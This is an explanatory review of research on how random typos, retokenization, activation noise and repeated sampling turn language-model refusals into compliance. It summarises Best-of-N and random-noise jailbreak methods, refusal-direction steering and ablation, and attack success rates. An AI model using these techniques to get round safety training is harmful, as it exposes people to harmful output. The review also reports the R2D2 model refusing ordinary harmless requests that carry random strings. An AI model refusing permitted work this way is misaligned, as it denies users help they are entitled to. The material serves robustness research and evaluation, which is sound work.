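# What random perturbations reveal about how language models represent refusal

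## What is refusal, and what counts as a random perturbation?

A chat model is a language model trained to hold conversations and follow instructions. Developers also train these models to decline certain requests, such as requests for help with fraud or violence. Researchers call this refusal, and they call it compliance when the model gives the user what they asked for. Whether a model refuses should depend on what the request means, and mostly it does. But a typo can also change the outcome, even though the user is still asking for the same thing. *Stochastic Monkeys at Play* (Vega, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta. The researchers took a small batch of copies of a harmful request and changed one character in each at random, without searching for a change that would work. The model complied with one of the copies.

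A stray letter would not affect refusal if the model tracked only the meaning of a request. It could change the outcome if the model compares some internal quantity with a threshold and the request starts out near that threshold, because noise could then push the quantity across. Deciding between such accounts requires some knowledge of how the model gets from the typed text to an answer.

### From text to the next token

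Before a language model processes text, a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. The tokenizer normally cuts a given text in one particular way, called the canonical tokenization. A typo often changes the tokenization as well as the spelling. *perturber* (2026), which describes a software service for making small test edits to prompts, notes that typos break common words into unusual sub-word tokens. Researchers can also change the tokenization without changing the text. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) distinguishes typos, which alter the visible text, from retokenization, which alters only how the text is cut and is invisible to human readers.

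Each token then becomes a vector, that is, a list of numbers. The model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), built on Meta's Llama design, holds 4,096 numbers per token and has 32 layers. The vector that a model holds for a token at a given layer is that token's activation. No layer replaces the vector it receives. Each one adds its output to a running total, the residual stream, which *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) describes as a shared communication channel among the model's components. With two numbers instead of 4,096, a token might start at (1, 0); a layer that adds (0.5, 2) leaves it at (1.5, 2). Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write one layer's work on the token at position *i* as two additions:

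$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}(x_{1:i}^{(l)}), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)})$$

The attention term brings in information from the current and earlier tokens. The MLP term, a small feed-forward network, transforms each token's vector separately. After the last layer, a matrix turns the vector into one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities (*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, 2024). The model outputs one token, appends it to the text and repeats.

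Each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so only the last position has access to the whole prompt. In a chat model, the last few positions hold formatting tokens that mark the end of the user's message, and Arditi and colleagues look for refusal there. A typo earlier in the message can change the answer's first word only by changing the activations at those positions.

*Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026) measures how much of a surface perturbation's effect remains where the answer begins, using three open models. It defines a surface perturbation as a character-level edit that preserves the user's intent. Swapping one letter for its neighbour on the keyboard rotated the activation at that token by 43 to 56 degrees on average and left its length about the same. Ten tokens later, less than 15 percent of the rotation remained. In Llama-3.1-8B, a typo ten tokens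 before the end of the message rotated the final activation by 4.7 degrees, whereas two different prompts differ there by 34.6 degrees on average. The effect is usually small by the time the answer begins, but it depends on where the edit is. Replacing a closing question mark with a slash rotated the final activation by 26.4 degrees.

### How training produces refusals

A language model that has only been pretrained on large amounts of text has little tendency to refuse. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that the base version of Llama-2-7B gave harmful output for 68.6 percent of a set of harmful instructions, while the chat version did so for none. Developers turn a base model into a chat model through supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, and through methods that train it towards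 preferred answers, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback.

Qi and colleagues argue that this training mostly changes the first few tokens of the answer. The chat version opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1 percent of cases. The base model, which had no safety training, produced harmful output 68.6 percent of the time. When they made it begin with a stock refusal phrase, that rate fell to between 2.1 and 16.4 percent, depending on the phrase. They attribute this pattern to how models are trained. People who write example answers do not start to help and then stop, and a model that always opens with a refusal is never penalized for what it would have written after another opening. The outcome therefore depends largely on a few token choices, and a small disturbance there can redirect a whole answer.

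Refusal of this sort is close to a binary classification of the request. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, an OpenAI paper by Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), says that ChatGPT's models had traditionally learned a "refusal boundary" based on the user's apparent intent. It shows two prompts that ask for the same technical information in different words; OpenAI's o3 model answered one in full and refused the other. For GPT-5, OpenAI made the reinforcement-learning reward the product of a helpfulness score and a safety score, each between 0 and 1, and the model learned to choose among a direct answer, a general answer without operational detail, and a refusal that points to alternatives. A flip from refusal to compliance is easy to identify in a model trained the older way, but perturbing one trained the newer way might only change how much detail it gives.

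Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) point out in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* that a chat model with no chain of thought has to settle on refusal or compliance before its first response token. A reasoning model writes out a chain of thought before answering, so the choice may come later. Yamaguchi and colleagues sampled several chains per prompt in four open reasoning models and found that fixing the chain sharply reduced the variation in outcomes, so the chain has some causal influence. In one model the first sentence was often enough to determine the outcome, and two openings with nearly the same meaning could lead to opposite outcomes. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) found that the activation at the first thinking token already predicted the final outcome well in four open reasoning models. Between 70 and 97 percent of prompts kept the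 same majority outcome whether thinking was on or off. The outcome is probably settled early for most prompts and stays open into the chain of thought for a minority.

### Directions, probes and interventions

The tools for studying refusal inside a model are easiest to follow in a toy case. Suppose activations had only two numbers and the model refused whenever the first exceeded 2. The model would then refuse a prompt whose activation is (3, 4).

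A direction in activation space is a vector of length 1, such as (1, 0) in two dimensions. An activation's component along a direction is the dot product of the two, so the activation (3, 4) has a component of 3 along (1, 0). In a real model, the refusal direction is one along which the activations for refused and accepted prompts differ.

A probe is a simple classifier, such as "first number above 2", trained on activations to predict some property from them. Ri and colleagues used a linear probe that separated eventual refusals from compliances with a score of 0.84 to 0.95, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A similar classifier given only the text of the first thinking token did hardly better than chance, so the information came from the activation rather than the word. A good probe shows that information is present, but not that the model uses it, and the probe can fail where the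 model does not. David and colleagues trained a probe to detect malicious prompts. At a fixed rate of false alarms, a handful of ordinary typing errors cut its detection rate from 97.4 to 85.4 percent. When they checked a few examples with the same kind of errors, the model's own responses stayed functionally the same.

Interventions give more direct evidence about causes. Steering adds a vector to the activations while the model runs. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the usual form, $x' = x + c\,r$, where *r* is the direction and the coefficient *c* sets the strength and sign. Positive values induce refusal even of harmless requests, and negative values suppress it. In the toy case, adding (−2, 0) moves (3, 4) to (1, 4), and the refusal disappears. Ablation removes the activation's component along a unit direction $\hat{r}$, $x' = x - \hat{r}\hat{r}^{\mathsf{T}}x$,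 which moves (3, 4) to (0, 4).

Neither result would mean much if any change of the same size had the same effect. To check this, experimenters use a matched-norm random control, which is a random vector of the same length as the vector under test. The steering vector (−2, 0) has length 2. The random vector (1.2, −1.6) has the same length, but adding it moves the prompt to (4.2, 2.4), where the model still refuses. Another random vector of that length, (−1.6, 1.2), would have ended the refusal, so experimenters need to test many control vectors.

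An early use of the control appears in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), on OpenAI's GPT-2-XL. A random vector as long as a vector for anger left the character of the completions largely unchanged, while one ten times as long shifted them noticeably. Yet over dozens of prompts, the random vector changed the output tokens more than the anger vector did, so a random vector can affect the output without steering it toward anything in particular. *Angular Steering* (2025) used a random plane as a control instead of a single vector. It rotated activations within a chosen plane, which moved models from refusal to compliance and back, and ran the same method on the random plane for comparison.

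### Where chance enters

Experiments on refusal have to distinguish three places where noise can enter. It can enter the text, through random changes to characters or to the tokenization. It can enter the activations, as in *The Rogue Scalpel*, where Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) added vectors of random direction to the residual stream. It can also enter when the model samples its next token, which leaves the prompt and the activations unchanged.

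Temperature governs this last source. The model divides every logit by the temperature *T* before applying the softmax:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

If there are two candidate first tokens, one with logit 2 that opens a refusal and one with logit 1 that opens a compliant answer, the refusal token has a probability of 73 percent at temperature 1 and 88 percent at temperature 0.5. Greedy decoding, which corresponds to temperature 0, always takes the top token. Vega and colleagues, Arditi and colleagues, and Korznikov and colleagues all used it by default because it lets an experimenter attribute a changed answer to the noise under study.

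This attribution is uncertain because labels can vary even when the prompt does not. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave 876 harmful requests to four open models, five times at each temperature, and had another model label every response as refusal, partial compliance or compliance. Depending on the model, 12 to 24 percent of requests received differing labels at temperature 1, and 5 to 12 percent still did at temperature 0. Part of the variation at temperature 0 comes from the hardware, probably from rounding in parallel arithmetic. Llama 3.1 8B gave five identical responses for 73.4 percent of requests, but Qwen 2.5 7B did so for only 17.6 percent. Part also comes from the labeling model, which gave mixed labels to 9 of the 154 Qwen requests whose five responses matched exactly. A study of typos therefore needs to rerun the unaltered prompt as a baseline, even under greedy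 decoding.

### Chance, search and the decision boundary

Most research on how small changes mislead neural networks concerns changes found by deliberate search. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, describe adversarial perturbations as small but intentionally worst-case. Researchers find an optimized perturbation by searching for a change that alters the model's behaviour, often using the model's gradients, whereas they draw a random perturbation without any feedback from the model.

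Optimized perturbations can have a much larger effect than random ones. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues trained networks to recognise handwritten digits. Optimized noise with a standard deviation of about 0.06, on pixels scaled from 0 to 1, made a network misclassify every digit. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the digits hardly readable, but the network still classified 51 percent correctly. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the optimized examples sit in low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around an input would rarely hit.

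Refusal shows a similar contrast, at least in one small model. Arditi and colleagues appended either an optimized string or a random string of equal length to 128 harmful instructions for Qwen 1.8B Chat. The activation's alignment with the refusal direction stayed high with the random string but dropped to about the level of harmless instructions with the optimized one. They tested only one optimized string, so the size of the gap may not carry over to other optimized strings.

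Random noise is better than an optimized search for studying how a model typically computes refusal, because random draws estimate how common weak points are. A successful search proves only that at least one exists, and it may be very rare. If 3 of 100 random draws turn a given refusal into compliance, the flip probability for that prompt and that kind of noise is roughly 3 percent. Random edits are also chosen without using any information about the model, unlike optimized strings, so if some prompts flip far more often than others, the difference comes from the prompts and the model. However, "typical" always means typical of a particular distribution, and uniformly random characters differ from the typos people make. Trying many draws and reporting whether any succeeded is also a mild form of search, and it gives a higher figure than the flip probability.

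On the threshold account, random noise probes the distance to a decision boundary, the set of inputs or activations at which the model switches between refusing and complying. Under greedy decoding, each prompt has nearly one answer, so the boundary is well defined. Under sampling, each prompt has only a probability of refusal, so the experimenter has to choose what probability, such as one half, marks the boundary. A prompt's margin is its distance to the boundary. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) defines this distance as the length of the smallest perturbation that changes the classifier's label, which is also the length of the best possible optimized perturbation. For random noise, the paper instead measures how far one must travel in a randomly chosen direction before the label changes. Older work on classifiers uses "margin" for the smallest distance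 over a whole training set, as *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) notes, but here it refers to a single prompt. The margin also needs a unit, since a prompt could be many character edits from the boundary and still be close to it in activation space.

In the toy case, the prompt at (3, 4) has a margin of 1. A random vector of length 2 flips it when the vector's first number is below −1, which happens for a third of all directions. With the same boundary and noise length, that share would be a quarter if activations had three numbers, and almost zero if they had 4,096. So in a space of that size, noise of this length should almost never push even a prompt this close across a flat boundary, unless the noise favours some directions over others.

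## How often does random noise turn a refusal into compliance?

Vega and colleagues made the first broad measurement of how often random noise overturns refusals. They tested 17 models on SORRY-Bench, a dataset of 450 requests split evenly across 45 categories of content that a model might refuse to produce. They had each model answer 25 randomly altered copies of every request under greedy decoding, then compared the results with its single answer to the unaltered request.

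The experiments used six kinds of noise. Three inserted a single string of random characters at the start of the request, at the end, or at a random position. The other three replaced, inserted or deleted individual characters scattered through the request. In the main experiments, the noise amounted to 5 percent of the request's length, or 10 characters for a 200-character request.

A language model judged whether each answer complied. If one answer judged compliant were enough to count a request as a success, a single mistake among its 25 answers could produce a false success. Three of the researchers therefore read 1,220 sets of 25 answers and chose how many answers had to be judged compliant for each kind of noise. The number with the lowest average error was one for strings at the start or end, two for inserted or deleted characters, and three for replaced characters and for strings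 at random positions. With replaced characters, requiring only one produced false successes for 19.7 percent of the requests that the model had refused every time. Requiring three cut this to 4.9 percent but missed 10.2 percent of the real successes.

The most effective kind of noise raised the success rate by 11.6 points (Llama 3.1 8B) to 21.6 points (Qwen 2 7B) in the five safety-trained Llama, Phi and Qwen models in the table below. The increase was larger in two smaller models, at 28.9 points for Phi 3 Mini and 32.0 points for Qwen 2 0.5B. The table averages over the three kinds of noise in each group. Its last column divides the gain from scattered changes by the share of requests that the model refused without noise.

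| Model | Success without noise (%) | Gain from an inserted string (points) | Gain from scattered changes (points) | Net share of refusals lost to scattered changes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.0 | 3.8 | 7.0 | 8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 23.6 | 1.8 | 12.1 | 16 |
| Llama 2 7B | 15.1 | 4.6 | 13.6 | 16 |
| Phi 3 Small | 16.7 | 6.8 | 20.2 | 24 |
| Vicuna 7B | 41.3 | 10.0 | 18.6 | 32 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 46.7 | 9.8 | 19.1 | 36 |
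| Mistral 7B | 65.3 | 17.6 | 20.4 | 59 |
| Zephyr 7B | 85.6 | 8.3 | 10.7 | 74 |

Vicuna, Mistral and Zephyr refuse some requests despite having had no explicit safety training. Zephyr's gain in compliance looks modest because it refused so little to begin with, but noise overturned about three quarters of its refusals. Refusals also seem easier to overturn in models that refuse less often. A threshold account would predict this if those models' refusals sit closer to the point where the outcome flips, but eight models with different training are not enough to settle the question.

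### What made refusals more or less fragile

Scattered changes increased compliance more than an inserted string did in every model in the table, and by about a factor of two or more in most of the safety-trained ones. The thresholds do not explain the gap, since scattered changes mostly had to meet the stricter ones. The gains also grew with the number of scattered changes but hardly at all with the length of an inserted string. Vega and colleagues suggest that scattered changes disrupt the tokenization of the request, so the model receives an unfamiliar sequence whose meaning it can still recover. An inserted string leaves most of the original tokens unchanged.

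In all five safety-trained models, strings placed at the end of the request overturned fewer refusals than scattered changes did. This doesn't fit well with the idea that noise works simply by displacing the activation where the answer begins, because those strings sit right next to that position, and edits close to it tend to move the final activation most. How the noise changes the request's words seems to matter more than how close it is to the answer. Perhaps broken words weaken the model's evidence that a request is harmful but leave enough meaning for it to answer. If so, the noise would be more likely to push the activation in some directions than in others.

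Random noise is much less effective than a search such as PAIR, in which a second model keeps rewriting the request in response to the target's answers. On Llama 3.1 8B, PAIR raised the attack success rate by 83.1 percentage points within 27 tries, while the best random noise raised it by 19.1 points within 25. Both results count a request as a success if any try succeeds. PAIR's rewrites tend to soften the request, so part of its advantage may come from asking for less.

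Larger models usually had lower success rates, but Phi 3 Medium complied more than the smaller Phi 3 Mini, and Qwen 2 7B more than Qwen 2 1.5B. However, a model can have a high success rate because it accepts more requests even without noise. Phi 3 Medium complied with 29.1 percent of the unaltered requests, and Phi 3 Mini with 20.2 percent. Scattered changes raised these rates by 24.2 and 26.2 percentage points respectively, so noise affected the larger model slightly less. Measured by this increase, larger models were slightly more resistant to noise in the Llama 2, Phi 3 and Qwen 2 families, but not in Vicuna.

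Training may matter more than size. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, audited 21 open models and found that refusal tendencies stay stable across generations and sizes within a model family. Size seems to help against deliberately chosen changes, though. When *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) substituted selected words in harmful requests, the 2-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 stopped refusing in 19.5 percent of cases and the 27-billion-parameter version in 7.6 percent.

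A system prompt that urges the model to be safe also helps, but it doesn't remove the effect. It lowered the success rate of unaltered requests to Llama 3 8B from 23.6 to 9.1 percent. With this prompt, scattered changes still raised the rate by 8.7 points.

Quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory, disturbs the model instead of the prompt. Vega and colleagues found that 8-bit quantization changed success rates by no more than 5 points. At 4 bits, most models became less safe. For Llama 3 8B, the success rate rose by 1.1 points on unaltered requests and by 14.9 points on requests with scattered changes. Quantization apparently left many of its refusals in place but made them easier to overturn, as one would expect if it had moved them closer to a threshold. Llama 2 7B barely changed. Qwen 2 7B complied less often at 4 bits, but its answers also got worse,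 and one switched from English to Chinese partway.

*SafeStart* (2026) disturbed a mixture-of-experts model in another way, by reducing the number of sub-networks, or experts, that it runs for each token. Going from eight experts to six changed one plain harmful request from refusal to compliance and another from compliance to refusal. Rerunning the unmodified model also produced one change in each direction. Going to two experts raised compliance from 1.3 to 31.6 percent and produced 67 degenerate answers. When the request came with an instruction that discouraged refusing, going to four experts lowered compliance from 10.0 to 3.2 percent, so a disturbance can also strengthen refusals.

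### Noise in the text against chance in the sampling

Under greedy decoding, adding noise to a request produces 25 different answers instead of one. Sampling removes this advantage because the unaltered request also gets 25 different answers. At temperature 1, drawing 25 samples without noise raised the success rate on Llama 3 8B from 23.6 to 44.9 percent. Adding scattered changes to the text barely changed that rate, and inserting strings lowered it by 12.7 points.

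The comparison is unfair to scattered changes, which needed two or three compliant answers to count as a success, while unaltered requests needed only one. When one compliant answer out of 25 was enough for both, scattered changes added 10.0 points for Llama 3 8B and 20.0 for Phi 3 Small at temperature 1, but subtracted 6.3 points for Llama 3.1 8B. These figures include more judge errors than the calibrated ones, so the true effect of scattered changes probably lies between the two sets.

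For strings at the end of the request, the same rule applied with and without the strings, and the noise reduced compliance. Llama 3.1 8B complied at least once with 34.0 percent of unaltered requests, but with only 16.9 percent when every sample carried a fresh random string. For some requests, the string must have made a typical sample less likely to comply, so random noise does not consistently push the model towards compliance. Much of the noise's success under greedy decoding may come from giving the model many slightly different starting points, a few of which happen to end in compliance.

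### A model trained to resist gibberish

R2D2 is a version of Zephyr 7B trained to resist optimized strings at the end of harmful requests, all of them 20 tokens long, or very roughly 25 characters. Vega and colleagues tested it with random strings instead, and the result depended strongly on length. The success rate was 62.0 percent on unaltered requests, 70.5 percent with 5 random characters at the end, 25.5 percent with 25, and 19.1 percent with 45. R2D2 therefore refused some requests with the longer strings attached that it accepted without them.

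R2D2 also refused harmless requests. The researchers added the same kind of strings to 80 harmless prompts. With 25 random characters, R2D2 complied in only 44.7 percent of its answers, compared with 84.9 percent for the original Zephyr. Many of R2D2's refusals repeated the refusal sentence from its training word for word. The model seems to have learned a shortcut in training, which is to refuse when it sees a long unintelligible string.

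The content of the request still mattered, since R2D2 complied in just 4.6 percent of its answers to harmful requests with strings of that length. Gibberish and harmfulness both seem to contribute to refusal. Deleting characters, which leaves no block of gibberish, raised R2D2's success rate from 62.0 to 86.4 percent.

Other kinds of safety training also reduce the effect of noise without eliminating it. Circuit breaking, a fine-tuning method that makes a model's output break down when it starts to produce harmful content, cut the success rate of unaltered harmful requests on Mistral 7B from 65.3 to 13.5 percent. Scattered changes to the requests raised it to 33.2 percent. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) tested a newer method against up to 7,200 noisy copies of each request. The method reduced the share of requests with at least one successful copy from 98 to 14 percent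 for Llama 2 7B and from 82 to 12 percent for Gemma 2 2B. Two existing methods did slightly better on Gemma. Given the R2D2 results, models with gains like these should also be tested on harmless requests with the same noise.

### How far the numbers can be trusted

Success rates of this kind depend heavily on the number of tries. If every try has the same independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *K* tries is

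$$P = 1 - (1-p)^K$$

as Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, point out. With *p* at 1 percent and 25 tries, *P* is already 22 percent. R2D2 provides a real case: with 25 random characters at the end of harmful requests, 4.6 percent of single answers complied, but 25.5 percent of requests drew at least one compliant answer. A success rate over 25 tries can therefore look dramatic when single flips are rare.

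The proper baseline for random noise is the unaltered request with the same number of tries. Nguyen and colleagues sampled 100 answers from Llama 2 7B to each of 50 unaltered harmful requests at temperature 0.8. In their single-try test, the model had complied with none of these requests. With 100 tries, it complied at least once with 100 percent of them according to a search for refusal phrases, 80 percent according to a trained classifier, and 50 percent according to a language model that scored how specific and convincing the answers were. An informal reading by hand gave about 42 percent. Some of the apparent successes were incoherent text that contained words from the request and no refusal phrase.

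False positives accumulate over many tries, as real successes do. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected 6,642 answers from several attacks on four open models, all flagged as harmful by an automated judge. Human raters found only 1,437 of them harmful. Four other judges did little better than chance on a selection with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers. This selection makes the judges look less accurate than they are overall, because it leaves out the many plain refusals that a judge recognizes easily, but it is the right one for checking whether a reported success is real.

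Repeated sampling with random character noise, the method of Hughes and colleagues, had the highest reported success rate of the attacks tested on Gemma-3-1B, but the lowest after Vega and colleagues multiplied each rate by the share of flagged answers that were truly harmful. This correction is probably too severe for requests that drew several flagged answers, since one harmful answer is enough for the attack to succeed. Even so, uncalibrated rates for random noise deserve little confidence, and the human calibration is one of the study's main strengths.

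The rate also depends on how partial compliance is counted. In Larsen's reruns of unaltered requests, responses were labeled as refusal, partial compliance or compliance, and on average 24.9 percent of requests received more than one label. Counting partial compliance as compliance reduced the figure to 17.8 percent, and counting it as refusal reduced it to 11.4 percent. So more than half of these label changes could be shifts in how much the model held back.

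The choice of requests also affects the result. In Larsen's results for Llama 3.1 8B, 89 percent of the requests that mentioned copyrighted material were unstable, but none of the 15 requests about self-harm were. SORRY-Bench also includes requests for medical, legal and financial advice, which many developers would not want a model to refuse. A dataset with many borderline requests will make refusal look fragile.

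Finally, noise can damage the request itself. Vega and colleagues kept the noise light to avoid this and judged every answer against the original request, so an answer to a misread request should normally not count as compliance. Results under heavy noise would therefore understate how fragile refusal is, though they could also overstate it if a judge mistakes a confused answer for compliance.

The concern applies to more capable models too. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that simulated keyboard errors lowered the average accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on ordinary tasks by 9.3 points with reasoning switched off, compared with 8.0 points for the older GPT-4o. Switching reasoning on did not make up for the disruption. When noise changes such a model's response from refusal to compliance, the model may still have failed to understand the request, so experimenters need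 to measure comprehension as well as refusal.

### Rates on newer models

Most of the models in the original study date from 2023 and 2024, and later measurements differ from it in design. GPT-4o allows the closest comparison. When Vega and colleagues tested it in November 2024, it complied with 34.9 percent of the unaltered requests. Deleting characters raised that rate by 9.3 percentage points, and the other kinds of noise raised it by 2.7 to 5.3. *Prompt Injection Evaluations* (2026) found that GPT-4o complied partially or fully with 4.4 percent of perturbed prompts and its successor, GPT-4.1, with 5.3 percent, so the newer model was no more resistant to noise.

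Small open models show little improvement either. Across all of Larsen's seeds and temperatures, the label changed at least once for 26.3 percent of requests with Qwen 2.5 7B and 27.7 percent with the newer Qwen 3 8B, even though Qwen 3 refused more often (92.5 percent of answers against 81.3 percent). Gemma 3 12B was the most stable of the four models, at 18.4 percent, and had the lowest refusal rate. The models that refused more often did not have more stable refusals here, unlike the older models under text noise.

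For the largest current models, developers report results on plain requests and on deliberate attacks. OpenAI states that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in a set of attacks designed to get help with hacking, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also reports safer answers to difficult requests in general and fewer unnecessary refusals.

Models have improved less steadily on plain requests. Anthropic describes high rates of harmless answers for Claude Opus 5, but its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. According to *Section 8*, a third-party summary of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, that model answered harmlessly 97.84 percent of the time, 1.4 percentage points less often than Claude Opus 4.6.

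These figures limit how often the models fail on a single plain try, but none of them is a flip probability under random noise. They are much less informative about repeated tries. If every harmful request had the same 2.16 percent chance of a bad answer from Claude Mythos Preview, and tries were independent, 42 percent of requests would draw at least one bad answer in 25 tries. If the failures always came from the same few requests, the share would stay at 2.16 percent regardless of the number of tries.

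## What do repeated trials reveal about individual prompts?

The success rate over a set of prompts can be the same whether a few refusals are very fragile or many are slightly fragile. These cases differ in how the flip probability, *p*, varies from prompt to prompt. A refusal survives one random perturbation with probability 1 − *p* and *k* independent ones with probability $(1-p)^k$, so the probability of at least one success is $1-(1-p)^k$, the formula given earlier.

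Suppose every prompt in a set has a 2 percent chance of flipping on each try. About 40 percent of the prompts will flip at least once in 25 tries, and about 87 percent will in 100. Suppose instead that 40 percent of the prompts flip on almost every try and the rest never do. The success rate is then 40 percent after both 25 and 100 tries. The 25-try figure is therefore about the same whether every refusal flips occasionally or most never flip, but plotting the success rate against the number of tries can distinguish the two cases.

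The curve starts at the average flip probability, which is the success rate for a single try. For a given average, repeated tries flip the most prompts when all prompts share the same *p*. If *p* varies, more of the flips land on prompts that have already flipped. This effect was large for R2D2, the model trained to resist gibberish. With 25 random characters at the end, harmful requests had an average 4.6 percent chance of compliance per try. If every request had shared that chance, 69 percent would have drawn at least one compliant answer in 25 tries. Only 25.5 percent did, because the flips were concentrated on a minority of requests.

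A refusal that never flips in a short experiment may still be fragile. A prompt with a flip probability of 11 percent has about a 5 percent chance of getting through 25 tries without a flip.

### Thousands of tries per prompt

In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) measured the curve over a much longer range. They took 159 harmful requests and gave each model up to 10,000 randomly altered copies of each at temperature 1, stopping when the model complied. An automated grader flagged harmful answers, which the researchers then reviewed by hand. The models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, so the shape of the curves matters more here than the success rates. The version published at the NeurIPS conference in 2025 reports similar success against reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1.

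GPT-4o complied with 50 percent of the requests within 100 tries and with 89 percent within 10,000. The requests therefore cannot all have the same probability of success on each try. If they did, each further 100 tries should succeed on half of the remaining requests, and practically none would be left after 10,000 tries, rather than 11 percent.

For most models, the success rate after *N* tries followed a power law:

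$$-\log(\text{success rate}) = aN^{-b}$$

When the success rate is high, the left side is close to the share of prompts that the model still refuses, so this share falls in proportion to *N* to the power −*b*. With *b* at 0.4, close to the fitted value for GPT-4o, after ten times as many tries the model still refuses about 40 percent of the prompts it was refusing before. Curves fitted to the first 1,000 tries predicted the success rate after 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points for text. The predictions were too low for the models with the highest final rates.

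Hughes and colleagues also resampled answers to the unaltered requests 500 times. With noise, the success rate on three models was 24 to 68 percent, or 3.5 to 22 times the rate without noise. This gain is much larger than the one Vega and colleagues found at temperature 1, but the two studies used different models, noise and requests.

The curves also rose more steeply with noise than without it. If noise had multiplied every flip probability by the same factor, it would have shifted the curve sideways without changing *b*, because each try with noise would have been equivalent to several without it. The steeper curve suggests that noise raised the smallest probabilities by the largest factors. The evidence is modest, since 500 tries without noise produced few successes on some models.

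Most of the variation that produced flips came from changes to the text rather than from sampling. When Hughes and colleagues repeated the text experiment at temperature 0, the success rate fell by between 0.7 percent (Claude 3 Opus) and 27.7 percent (Gemini 1.5 Pro). Resampling unaltered requests 500 times at temperature 0 barely raised the success rate.

### Does the same noise work twice?

A flip at temperature 1 could come from the altered text or from a lucky sample. To find out, Hughes and colleagues took the altered texts that had succeeded and ran each one another 100 times. Averaged over six models, the same text worked again 29 percent of the time at temperature 1, ranging from 15 percent for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 46 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. At temperature 0 the average was 33 percent. (These averages come from the paper's figures for each model, which do not match some of its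 summary figures.)

The particular noise added to a prompt matters a great deal, but it usually makes compliance possible without making it the most likely outcome. For a prompt with a flip probability of 1 percent, an altered copy that had worked once would work again 1 percent of the time if the particular noise made no difference. If the noise fully determined the outcome, one copy in 100 would work every time. A repeat rate of 29 percent would fit an intermediate case, in which three or four copies in 100 each work about 29 percent of the time.

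The results at temperature 0 support this reading, since most of the altered texts worked either nearly every time or almost never. Those that worked had apparently made compliance the model's most likely response, while the others had probably succeeded at first by chance during sampling.

Hughes and colleagues found no pattern that set the successful noise apart. They gave models lists of successful and unsuccessful texts and asked for a description of each, and the descriptions did not differ in any significant way. This is a weak test, because a model could easily miss a pattern such as which word the noise had broken.

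The prompts differed much more consistently. Hughes and colleagues ranked them by the number of tries before the first flip, with prompts that never flipped tied for last. For most pairs of models, the rankings had a correlation of 0.6 to 0.8, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The real agreement is probably stronger, because a single run is a crude measure of difficulty. A prompt with a flip probability of 1 percent needs 100 tries on average, but its first flip can easily come anywhere between the 11th try and the 229th by chance.

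Something about the request therefore makes its refusal easy or hard to disrupt across models from different companies, perhaps because developers train on similar examples of what to refuse. Larsen found a related pattern in unaltered prompts, whose labels were somewhat more stable when the prompt contained obviously harmful keywords and less stable when it had several sentences. A simple classifier using only surface features, such as word length and the number of sensitive terms, scored 0.73 at identifying unstable prompts, where 0.5 is guessing.

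A version of Llama 3 8B trained with circuit breaking was the exception in the rankings. Its correlations with other models were only 0.3 to 0.5. Hughes and colleagues take this as a sign that circuit breaking protects models in a qualitatively different way. Training can apparently change which refusals are fragile, as well as how many.

### Why a power law implies a wide spread

In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) point out that for any one prompt, the chance that the model refuses all *k* tries falls exponentially with *k*. They confirmed this prompt by prompt in the data from Hughes and colleagues. The power law appears only in the average across prompts, so it must come from how flip probabilities vary between them.

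For small *p*, the chance of surviving *k* tries is close to $e^{-pk}$. A prompt with *p* = 3/*k* has a 5 percent chance of surviving, while one with *p* = 0.1/*k* has a 90 percent chance. After *k* tries, the survivors are mostly prompts with a flip probability of about 1/*k* or less, so we can estimate the distribution of flip probabilities from the survival curve. Half of GPT-4o's refusals survived 100 tries, so roughly half of the prompts had a flip probability below 1 percent. Eleven percent survived 10,000 tries, so roughly one in nine had a flip probability below 0.01 percent.

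If the share of survivors falls as $k^{-b}$, the share of prompts with a flip probability below some small value *x* must then shrink as $x^b$. Schaeffer and colleagues prove a precise version. Under mild conditions, the average follows a power law with exponent *b* if and only if the density of flip probabilities near zero has the form

$$f(p) \approx C\,p^{\,b-1}$$

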